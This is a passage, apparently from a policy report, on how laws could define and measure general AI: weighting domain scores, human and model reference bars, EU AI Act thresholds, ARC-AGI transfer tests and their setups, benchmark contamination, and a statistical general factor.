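| Knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning | 40% | 36.0 | 52% | 46.5 |
| Working memory, vision, hearing | 30% | 14.0 | 28% | 12.8 |
| Memory storage, memory retrieval, speed | 30% | 7.0 | 20% | 4.6 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **57.0** | **100%** | **63.9** |
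| **General at a cutoff of 60?** | | **No** | | **Yes** |

Under the proposed weights, GPT-5 crosses the cutoff with the same answers. This is surprising because Reynolds' main complaint was that equal weights are too forgiving of a model with no lasting memory. The proposed weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7%, so GPT-5 loses less for having none. If an ability is indispensable, a weighted sum is a poor way to express that, and a minimum score for that domain would do it directly.

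When models have similar scores, a smaller change in weights is enough to move one across a cutoff. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example of a model whose score could set the cutoff. In their data, GPT-4o averages 63.8% on four benchmarks with equal weights, and Mistral Large is just below it at 63.5%. If mathematics counts double, GPT-4o averages 60.6% and Mistral Large averages 61.9%, which puts Mistral Large above the cutoff.

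### Political choices presented as measurement

A company that scores just above a cutoff could fairly complain that the regulator made a political decision and presented it as a measurement. The OECD largely accepts this premise, calling weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them. Hobbhahn and colleagues include a version in which the enforcement authority weights each benchmark by how important it thinks that benchmark is.

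The OECD argues that an index can still be valid without objective weights if the whole process is transparent, its makers state their aims, and they test how far the results depend on their choices. When the weights are published, a company or a court can challenge specific choices, for example by pointing out that memory counts three times or that a wage-based weight favours highly paid professions. They would have much less to challenge if an official simply declared a model general.

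This reply is partly right, but publishing the weights doesn't make them reasonable, and it lets companies see which domain they would lose least by failing. Regulators should also show which verdicts stay the same when the weights change. For research, Reynolds similarly recommends publishing the equal-weight score beside the alternative, with a range.

For example, a regulator could let each of the ten domains carry anything from 5% to 15% of the total. GPT-4's score would then range from 15.5% to 38.5%, and GPT-5's from 43.5% to 70.5%. At a cutoff of 40%, GPT-4 would be below and GPT-5 above under every permitted set of weights. At a cutoff of 60%, GPT-5's status would depend on the weights, so the regulator would need to defend its choice.

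## Setting the bar against humans or against other models

Before a regulator can weight or combine domain scores, it has to set a competence bar, the score that counts as good enough in a single domain. It can base the bar on the performance of a defined group of people (human-referenced scoring) or of other AI models (model-referenced scoring).

### Choosing the people

Suppose one person in 1,000 has learned to read chest X-rays. On a difficult set of scans, half of these trained people find the tumour and nobody else does. A model that also finds it would compare quite differently with each of four possible reference groups.

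| Reference group | Where it appears | What the model has matched |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | A possible reading of the US bill | Someone who can't read X-rays |
| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI | Usually the same |
| The 50th percentile of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level | The median trained reader |
| One person in 10^n | The planned scale for ADeLe demand levels | About one person in 2,000, or level 3.3 |

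The typical adult is a reasonable standard for everyday abilities, such as following a conversation, but a very weak one for specialist work. A standard set at a percentile of skilled adults is harder to beat, but someone has to define the skilled group in each domain. If the regulator counts only senior radiologists, for example, the bar rises.

The one-in-10^n scale gives every domain the same unit, but it treats rare skills as difficult. Roughly one person in 10,000 speaks Welsh, so translating a simple Welsh sentence would rate about level 4, even though small children in Wales can do it.

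Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a comparison group between the typical and the well-educated adult: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want to sample widely to capture the range of human ability, and they require the schooling because many real tasks depend on knowledge gained through formal education. The participants would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The evaluator would then calculate the percentage of participants that the system outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties.

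They describe a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That standard is well above the performance of a typical adult, because few people are above the median at everything. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be. A law that required a system to beat the median in every domain would therefore set a standard that most people fail.

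The average human score alone is also a poor bar because it doesn't show how much people's scores vary. Burden and colleagues point out that reaching 75% of the average can be a bad result on one test and an acceptable one on another. If the human average is 50%, a model that reaches 75% of it scores 37.5%. That model does worse than everyone if all people scored 50%, but it beats more than a third of them if their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

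### Finding enough people

Burden and colleagues want to check the ADeLe levels by giving a few hundred questions per domain to people recruited online. They expect a few dozen answers per question to be enough for the lower levels, where one person in 10 or one in 100 succeeds. That is optimistic for the one-in-100 level, since there is a 60% chance that none of 50 participants would succeed.

The higher levels are much harder to check. Confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would take about 100,000 participants, which Burden and colleagues call clearly infeasible. Even a group that large would have a 37% chance of including nobody who could solve it. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one success, the evaluator would need about 300,000 people for a single question. A multiple-choice question with four options wouldn't work, because a quarter of those who guessed would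 be right.

They suggest three ways around this. Evaluators could test people on moderately hard questions and extrapolate to harder ones, use a language model to pick out the hardest questions for human experts, or recruit people who are likely to succeed. Recruiting specialists biases the sample, but evaluators can sometimes correct for that. For example, if one person in 10,000 is a specialist, and only specialists can solve the problem, and a tenth of them do, then the success rate in the whole population is one in 100,000. Testing a few hundred specialists would be enough to estimate that rate.

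In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero and colleagues gave language models a question, a description of a group of people and that group's success rate, and asked them to estimate the rate in a larger population. On a set of reasoning tests where the true rate was known, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test, they were off by 12 to 16 points and had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates. The smaller groups' unadjusted success rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse.

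Romero and colleagues also used the method to check whether success becomes ten times rarer with each ADeLe level. They estimated a factor of about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension and expression. Going from level 1 to level 4 would therefore make success about 4,900 times rarer in attention but no rarer in comprehension. Both domains are among the four that Burden and colleagues chose for the EU test. The estimates are rough, because the data contain few questions at the highest levels, but they suggest that a cutoff of 4.0 would be a much higher bar in one domain than in another.

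### The quality of existing human baselines

Most benchmarks have no human baseline, meaning a measurement of how well people do on the same tasks. The review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found human baselines for 146 of the 451 language-model benchmarks it classified on this point, or about a third.

Existing human baselines are often small. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment. Nine people and 29 models answered the same 40 questions. The people averaged 45%, with a best score of 67.5% and a worst of 25%. Seven models beat the best person, 21 beat the human average, and all 29 matched or beat the worst person.

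Forty questions are also too few to support most of these verdicts. After a correction for testing so many models at once, only six of the 21 models scored reliably above the human average, and none scored reliably above the best person. The best score in a group tends to rise as the group grows, so a regulator could raise the bar set by the best person by recruiting more people.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, doesn't show how well people do without AI. Two people attempted each task, with a suggested limit of four hours, and both could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark compares each person's attempt with the average of three successful attempts by an agent running the same model. On most tasks the agent did worse than the better of the two people. This comparison is useful to a company deciding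 whether to keep a person involved, but counting only the agent's successful attempts may overstate its performance.

A regulator could at least require evaluators to describe their baselines properly. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, evaluators should state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. Evaluators must also report any differences between the human test and the AI test or, if there is no human baseline, explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

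### Whether a score means the same thing in a person and a model

Even with a large, well-chosen sample, a test may not measure the same ability in people and in models. Psychologists call the requirement that it does measurement invariance. A test meets this requirement if test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each possible score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score, ξ is the ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores.

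Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, explain how this can fail with a simple model:

score = a + b × ability + error

Here a is the score that a test-taker with no ability would expect, and b is how strongly the score reflects ability. Suppose that on a law exam a is 10 and b is 8 for people, while for models a is 60 and b is 3, because models have read many exam answers. Ignoring error, a score of 75 indicates an ability of about 8 in a person but only 5 in a model. An evaluator can look for such differences by estimating a and b separately for the two groups. A human pass mark indicates the same ability in a model only if both values match.

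Sühr and colleagues' worked example is a personality test, so it doesn't show that ability tests fail in the same way. Exam questions that both people and models have answered provide better evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, examined 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each tried by more than 300 medical students. They ranked the questions by how hard they were for the students and for 21 models, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.13.

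Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. The same was true of 76% of questions on the whole exam, so the students' hardest questions were barely harder than average for the models. The low correlation is partly a ceiling effect, since questions that nearly every model solves can't be ranked by difficulty. But the correlation was still only 0.39 on SAT mathematics questions, fewer of which were this easy for the models.

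Other studies mostly agree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. It found that difficulty for models had little or no correlation with most human-based measures, although these were indirect, such as school grade and answer length. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 on one set of reading questions, but on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, models were more confident of the right answer when children found the question harder. Romero and colleagues argue, however, that human and AI errors do correlate when researchers have a good measure of difficulty, as they do for addition and anagrams.

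A medical student who solves a hard licensing question has usually spent years studying and treating patients, so a correct answer suggests many other abilities. A model may have learned the answer from text without gaining those abilities. This weakens the assumption behind domain tests that success on a few tasks carries over to others. A regulator's claim would be easier to defend if it tested the actual work, as GDPval does, and claimed only that the system does those tasks as well as a particular group of people.

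### High-impact capabilities in the EU

Scoring a model against other models avoids the need to recruit human participants. The EU AI Act takes this approach in a stricter tier of rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify for this tier by having high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". According to Recital 111, the reason is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

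The definition has no criterion for how many kinds of task a model can do, because the models it covers have already qualified as general. It also means that some model always has high-impact capabilities, however weak or strong the best models are.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest setting the threshold at a reference model's combined benchmark score. To save money, the regulator could stop testing any model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

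Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the threshold every six months so that it falls between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. As the threshold rises, some older models would leave the tier. The regulator would therefore have to decide which models are the most advanced before it could set the threshold that identifies them. The benchmarks would also need regular replacement, and Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire one when the three best models score within a percentage point of its maximum.

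The Act combines this moving definition with a fixed threshold. Under Article 51, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, 100 times the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. The Commission can change the threshold, but until it does, a model above it stays above it no matter how far newer models advance.

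### A common scale for models

To compare today's models with those of two years ago, a regulator needs a scale that still works when benchmarks are replaced. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These results cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, but that is enough because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks. If a model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two results help show how much harder the new one is.

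The formula links a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D to the expected score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The slope s is higher when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 23% and GPT-5 should score 88%.

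The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. New data can still shift the other estimates, so a regulator would have to freeze them before writing a number into law. The difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high.

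A single capability number also can't measure breadth. Ho and colleagues accept that one number doesn't fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A regulator interested in generality would need a separate scale for each domain.

Measurement invariance can fail between models as well. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer that fine-tuned a model to score 10 percentage points higher on law would gain about 176 correct answers, compared with about 30 for the same improvement in chemistry. The law-trained model would look more capable in general, although it had improved in only one subject.

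### Three years under a fixed bar and a moving bar

Ho and colleagues list scores for 17 well-known models released between March 2023 and August 2025. Suppose a regulator tested a panel of skilled people in 2023 and found that their median performance corresponded to 1.5 on that scale. The regulator could keep 1.5 as a fixed bar, or use a moving bar that covers every model within 0.15 units of the best one so far.

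| Date | Models released so far | Best score | Above the fixed bar | Above the moving bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 1.60 | 1 | 1 (GPT-4) |
| End of 2024 | 9 | 2.28 | 8 | 2 (o1 and o1-mini) |
| August 2025 | 17 | 2.65 | 16 | 3 (GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4) |

The fixed bar separated the two models of 2023, but by August 2025 it covered every model on the list except Claude 2. Smaller models, which the list mostly leaves out, would reach it later, but not much later. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so developers that stayed one unit behind the leaders would cross any fixed bar less than two years after them.

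At the three dates in the table, the moving bar covers at most three of these models. It covers GPT-4 in 2023 but no longer does by the end of 2024, and it stops covering o1 the following year, although neither model has become less capable. How many models it covers depends heavily on the margin. In Ho and colleagues' full data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a slightly wider margin could cover several more companies. If one company pulled well ahead, the bar would stop covering all of its competitors, however capable they were.

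A bar that moves with the best model would also distort a breadth score. Suppose GPT-4 came close to the best model in eight of ten domains in 2023 and in none by 2025. If generality were measured by the number of domains passed, GPT-4 would go from general to narrow, even though it could still do all the same tasks. A moving bar is therefore a bad way to define generality, and "competently" in Article 3(63) makes more sense as a fixed standard.

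A fixed human bar also suits laws concerned with what AI can do to people. Aguirre's proposal is partly about machines replacing workers, and a model that can do an accountant's job can still do it after a better model comes out. The same reasoning applies to a ban on systems that match human performance, such as Sanders and Casar's. However, a law with a fixed bar will eventually cover nearly every new model. That is acceptable if the duties are light or if models at that level are dangerous, but not if the legislator meant to regulate only a few companies.

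A moving bar makes more sense when a regulator has to choose where to direct limited attention. A small technical staff can examine only a handful of models closely, and the newest ones have the least familiar risks. A moving bar is much less suitable for a specific danger. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after better models appear, but the law would stop regulating it just because those models had raised the bar.

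Regulators can also base the bar on a model's performance, for example by covering any system that scores at least as well as GPT-4o did on a set of stored tests. This is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, but a court might reasonably ask why GPT-4o's abilities mark the start of competence. A human bar would rise as models improved if a regulator retested its panel every few years and let people use the latest AI assistants, as *AppSci-Bench* did. A law with a fixed human bar should therefore specify which people are tested, when, and with which tools.

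## Testing transfer to unfamiliar kinds of task

A competence bar applies to tasks listed in advance, and a developer who knows the list can train a system on every task on it. Some researchers therefore think generality is the ability to learn new things, and a record of things already learned is poor evidence of it. An evaluator who agrees with them needs a transfer test, which measures how well a system handles kinds of task it hasn't encountered.

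### Skill that a developer can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a high score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, because the developer can produce skill at that task with built-in knowledge or training data. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With unlimited data, the program can play very well, but the stored moves don't help it play a different game.

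Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days ways to beat it reliably.

Skill at a task is better evidence of general ability in a person than in an AI system. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks. A chess program may have no such abilities. Adding more games to the test doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can train or program a system for each one.

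Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice showed. In simplified form, each task contributes:

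skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The evaluator multiplies the score on each task by the task's value and averages over all tasks. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needed 0.2 units of experience and the second needed 0.5, they score 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so by this measure the first is twice as intelligent on that task.

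Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which no general method can find. Chollet meant the formula as a guide for designing tests and didn't present it as the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

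Anyone measuring generality under this definition still has to choose the scope of tasks and how much each task is worth. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective".

### A simple transfer score

Chollet would compare two systems by how much practice each needs to reach a given level of skill. Giving both systems the same amount of practice and then measuring their skill is usually easier.

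The evaluator first chooses several held-out task families. New levels of a familiar game aren't enough, because they are only new samples of the same task. Next, the evaluator fixes the help that every system gets, including instructions, examples, attempts and tools. The evaluator then measures each system's score s, a baseline score b and the median score h of a human panel, and calculates:

T = (s − b) / (h − b)

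A transfer score of 0 means the system did no better than the baseline, and 1 means it matched the median person. For a finished model, the baseline can be a program that guesses at random. To find out what one batch of training contributed, as the UK bill's clause on transferable gains would require, a regulator should use the same model without that training as the baseline.

The table applies the formula to two invented systems, with a baseline of 20 and a human median of 80.

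| Help given | System A's score | A's transfer score | System B's score | B's transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 50 | 0.50 | 32 | 0.20 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 56 | 0.60 | 62 | 0.70 |
| Further training on 1,000 examples | 62 | 0.70 | 77 | 0.95 |

With a cutoff of 0.45, only A counts as general if the evaluator gives no examples, but both do with five. With a cutoff of 0.65, neither counts as general without examples, only B does with five, and both do after further training. B gains much more from the same practice, so Chollet would probably consider it more intelligent. A may have started ahead only because its developer had trained it on something similar.

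The right row depends on the law. If a law covers a system as sold, the evaluator should give it whatever help an ordinary user would. The US bill also counts systems that someone could easily modify, so the evaluator would have to consider further training as well, and a transfer cutoff would then cover almost any foundation model.

The distinction between giving a system examples and training it isn't always clear. In a 2024 competition on Chollet's test, the breakthrough technique was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters during the test using the few examples it is given.

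### Three generations of ARC tests

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1), is the longest-running attempt to measure this kind of learning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks avoid language and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and small numbers. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires more reasoning steps, so a typical task takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

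*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a different format, a set of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid and a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers also checked the games for overlap, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This is a rare concrete test for "distinct tasks", a phrase the EU AI Act leaves undefined, but it requires a program that solves each task, and nobody has one for nursing or contract law.

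The human results in the table come from *ARC-AGI-3* and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the ARC Prize foundation's competition. The AI scores for the two setups in the last row come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other AI scores come from the foundation, including its analysis of the 2025 results and its *Results*.

| Test | Human results | Earlier AI score | Best AI score, November 2026 |
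|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each task | 37.6% (December 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of ten people solved each game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on an adapted setup, 70.3% on the standard one |

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 because the designers kept only games that at least two of ten testers finished. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A law that set its cutoff at "human level" could therefore mean either 100% or 48%.

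The percentages also measure efficiency more than success. The score for each level is the number of actions the human took divided by the number the AI took, squared, with a cap for very efficient play. An AI that finished every game but took three times as many actions as the human baseline would score 11%. This suits Chollet's definition, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system can do a task at all should count the games it finished.

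If a legislator had set a legal cutoff of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no frontier model at the time would have come close to it. ARC Prize lists 19 later scored entries, dated July to November, and seven of them are above 50%. The exact cutoff would have mattered little, because the same seven entries exceed any cutoff between 36% and 72%.

But those verdicts are odd. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a broad language model in any ordinary sense, yet a 50% cutoff would make it general under ARC-AGI-1 (where it scored 89.0%) or ARC-AGI-2 (61.3%) and narrow under ARC-AGI-3 (2.8%). The foundation wants to test for what people can still do and AI can't, a gap it describes as a moving target. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027. Such a test can't provide a lasting legal threshold, because its makers replace it when AI catches up.

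### What the two setups allowed

Under the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, a model keeps any notes it chooses to write but loses its private reasoning after every move, so it has to work out much of the game again each time. When OpenAI examined this setup in July, the oldest messages also disappeared once the history passed 175,000 characters. In the adapted setup, OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

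The effect on later models was larger. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one, both at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
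| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Fable's 97.7% is probably an adapted result, because it is far above the standard score that Faisal gives, but ARC Prize doesn't label it. At a cutoff of 75%, only Fable would count as general on the standard setup, while all four models in the table would on the adapted one.

Both setups have decent arguments in their favor. OpenAI argued that the adapted one better matches how its models run in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. ARC Prize replied that a shared interface without provider-specific features allows fair comparisons, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. ARC Prize has reported both scores since September.

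The adapted setup is better for a legal test because the law concerns what a system can do when people use it. Human testers also remembered their own thoughts between moves, so the comparison with people is less fair if the model can't remember its own. But a regulator shouldn't let the company choose the setup. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 with the 99.9% figure, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, while a company that wanted to stay below a threshold would prefer the 62.7%.

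Testing a model as its developer sells it still leaves out software that other people write. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reached 99% on the public games without changing either model. That figure overstates performance, because they reran low-scoring games on the stronger model and kept the better result, and because the public games are easier than the private ones. Even so, a model could be below a legal cutoff at release and above it a month later because someone other than its developer published new software.

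Such software can also contain its developers' insight into the test. In one early experiment, software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that software built around a few known games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### Whether skill in one area carries over to others

The simplest way to measure transfer between domains is to train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on an equal amount of other material, then test both on subjects that neither set of material covers. Comparisons of finished models, such as those by Zhou and colleagues, are less conclusive because the models differ in more than how much mathematics training they received.

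The ARC Prize Foundation expects transfer to be limited. It argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models do well where they already know the subject and a program can check their answers during training. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but a program can't check most teaching or negotiation. If that argument is right, a model could improve a lot at mathematics without becoming much better at teaching.

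The ARC scores give some support to this view. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the same foundation based both tests on the same ideas. The standard setup explains part of the gap, since ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require a model to remember a long series of moves.

Purpose-built systems are stronger evidence that a system can score well on transfer without having breadth. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard setup, though on a different set of private games. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier. It is far too small to be a useful general chatbot. Both systems solved puzzles they hadn't seen, but only puzzles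 of one broad type. A regulator who used ARC as the only test of generality could put a puzzle solver and a frontier model in the same legal category.

A better transfer test would therefore use held-out task families that differ from one another as much as the law's domains do, such as an invented legal code, an unfamiliar machine to repair and a made-up language. Building one would take a lot of work. The ARC designers tried 414 candidate games on 486 people and ended up with 135, all in a single format.

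### Proving that a task was held out

A model can be familiar with a kind of task even when the test questions are kept secret. While checking Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

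That doesn't mean it had seen the private tasks. A developer can get much of the same benefit by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that a new private one closely resembles some of them. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

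Chollet distinguishes tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. Only the second kind rules out the possibility that the developer prepared the system for the test. Since March 2026 every developer has known what an ARC-AGI-3 game looks like, and OpenAI was studying its low scores closely by July. GPT-6 Astra may have reached 99.9% because it learns much better than earlier models, because its training included many similar games, or both. ARC Prize reports that the model invented its own shorthand for tracking games and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That is impressive, but someone who had practised hundreds of similar games might also play efficiently. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed without the training records.

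An evaluator can look for leaks by comparing scores on public and private tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* cites the company Poetiq, which found that many models did significantly worse on ARC's semi-private tasks than on its public ones. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. ARC-AGI-3's sets aren't, so GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 13.3% on the public games to 7.8% on the semi-private ones can't be taken as evidence of leaks. Whenever the foundation tests a developer's model, the semi-private set also passes through that developer's servers, which creates a small risk of exposure.

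A regulator has a few advantages over a benchmark's designers. It could require the company to hand over a fixed copy of the model, then commission new task families and run the test on its own machines. It could also demand access to the training data and search it for similar tasks. This would make a single test fairly convincing. But the task families would become less useful once companies learned what they contained, so the regulator would need new ones of roughly equal difficulty for each test, and would have to show a court that they were equally difficult.

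### The case for measuring performance instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as expected performance across a range of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. How a model acquired its skills doesn't affect the measure, and they reject the idea that evaluators should look for intelligence behind its results. If a robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.6 at badminton and 0.3 at polo, and the three are equally likely, its generality is 0.6.

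Their main evidence is that ARC scores don't predict much that users care about. A model that does better on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as answering questions and writing code. Their charts cover models from 2025 or earlier, so this may not hold for current ones, but the puzzle solvers in the 2026 competition provide similar evidence.

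A thought experiment about three engineers is less persuasive. The first trains a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports require incompatible things. The third trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. But the third robot practised polo and the first didn't, so the story shows only that practice helps.

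Dhar and colleagues' formal argument also has a gap. They define generality as an average, but add a second measure because two models with the same average can fail in very different places. The second measure is based on how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and a narrower spread counts as more general. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 4. The printed formula gives the first a generality of 1.22 and the second 0.43, although the second can do everything the first can and more. A regulator should keep the average and ignore the second measure.

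The average still depends on which tasks the evaluator includes and how likely each one is. If half of the robot's matches were handball and a quarter each were badminton and polo, its generality would rise from 0.6 to 0.675. Dhar and colleagues want a diverse and representative sample of tasks, chosen again for each evaluation, but they don't explain how to draw one.

Even so, their definition fits the law better than Chollet's. The EU AI Act covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model trained separately in 40 occupations can do that even if it would learn a 41st poorly. The model has the same effect on someone who loses a job to it, or uses it to commit fraud, whether it gained the skill through extensive training or learned it efficiently.

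Held-out tasks remain useful for estimating performance on unfamiliar tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing on n tasks instead of one reduces the possible error in predicting performance on related, unseen tasks by a factor of about √n, so 16 tasks would cut it to about a quarter. The result depends on the tasks being a random sample. If the developer trained on those 16, the model's score on them no longer predicts how it will do on the rest.

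## Using a general factor from test statistics

A regulator could more easily predict how a model will do on untested tasks if scores on different tests rose and fell together. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores do this, and the general factor, or g, summarises the pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. Biologists have found similar factors in dogs, deer and orangutans.

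The same analysis would give each AI model a single score. Despite its name, a general factor describes how scores vary across a group of models, not how many kinds of work any one of them can do.

### Extracting one dimension from a table of scores

Suppose five chatbots take three tests with scores from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Writing | Mathematics | Programming | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
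| A | 30 | 20 | 30 | −2.3 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | −1.0 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 | 0.0 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 50 | 0.7 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 80 | 2.6 |

The scores mostly rise together. Writing correlates at 0.92 with mathematics and 0.89 with programming, and mathematics correlates at 0.74 with programming.

Principal component analysis turns this pattern into one number per chatbot. The analyst first standardises each test, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1. The method then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across the chatbots, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, defines a model's factor score in this way:

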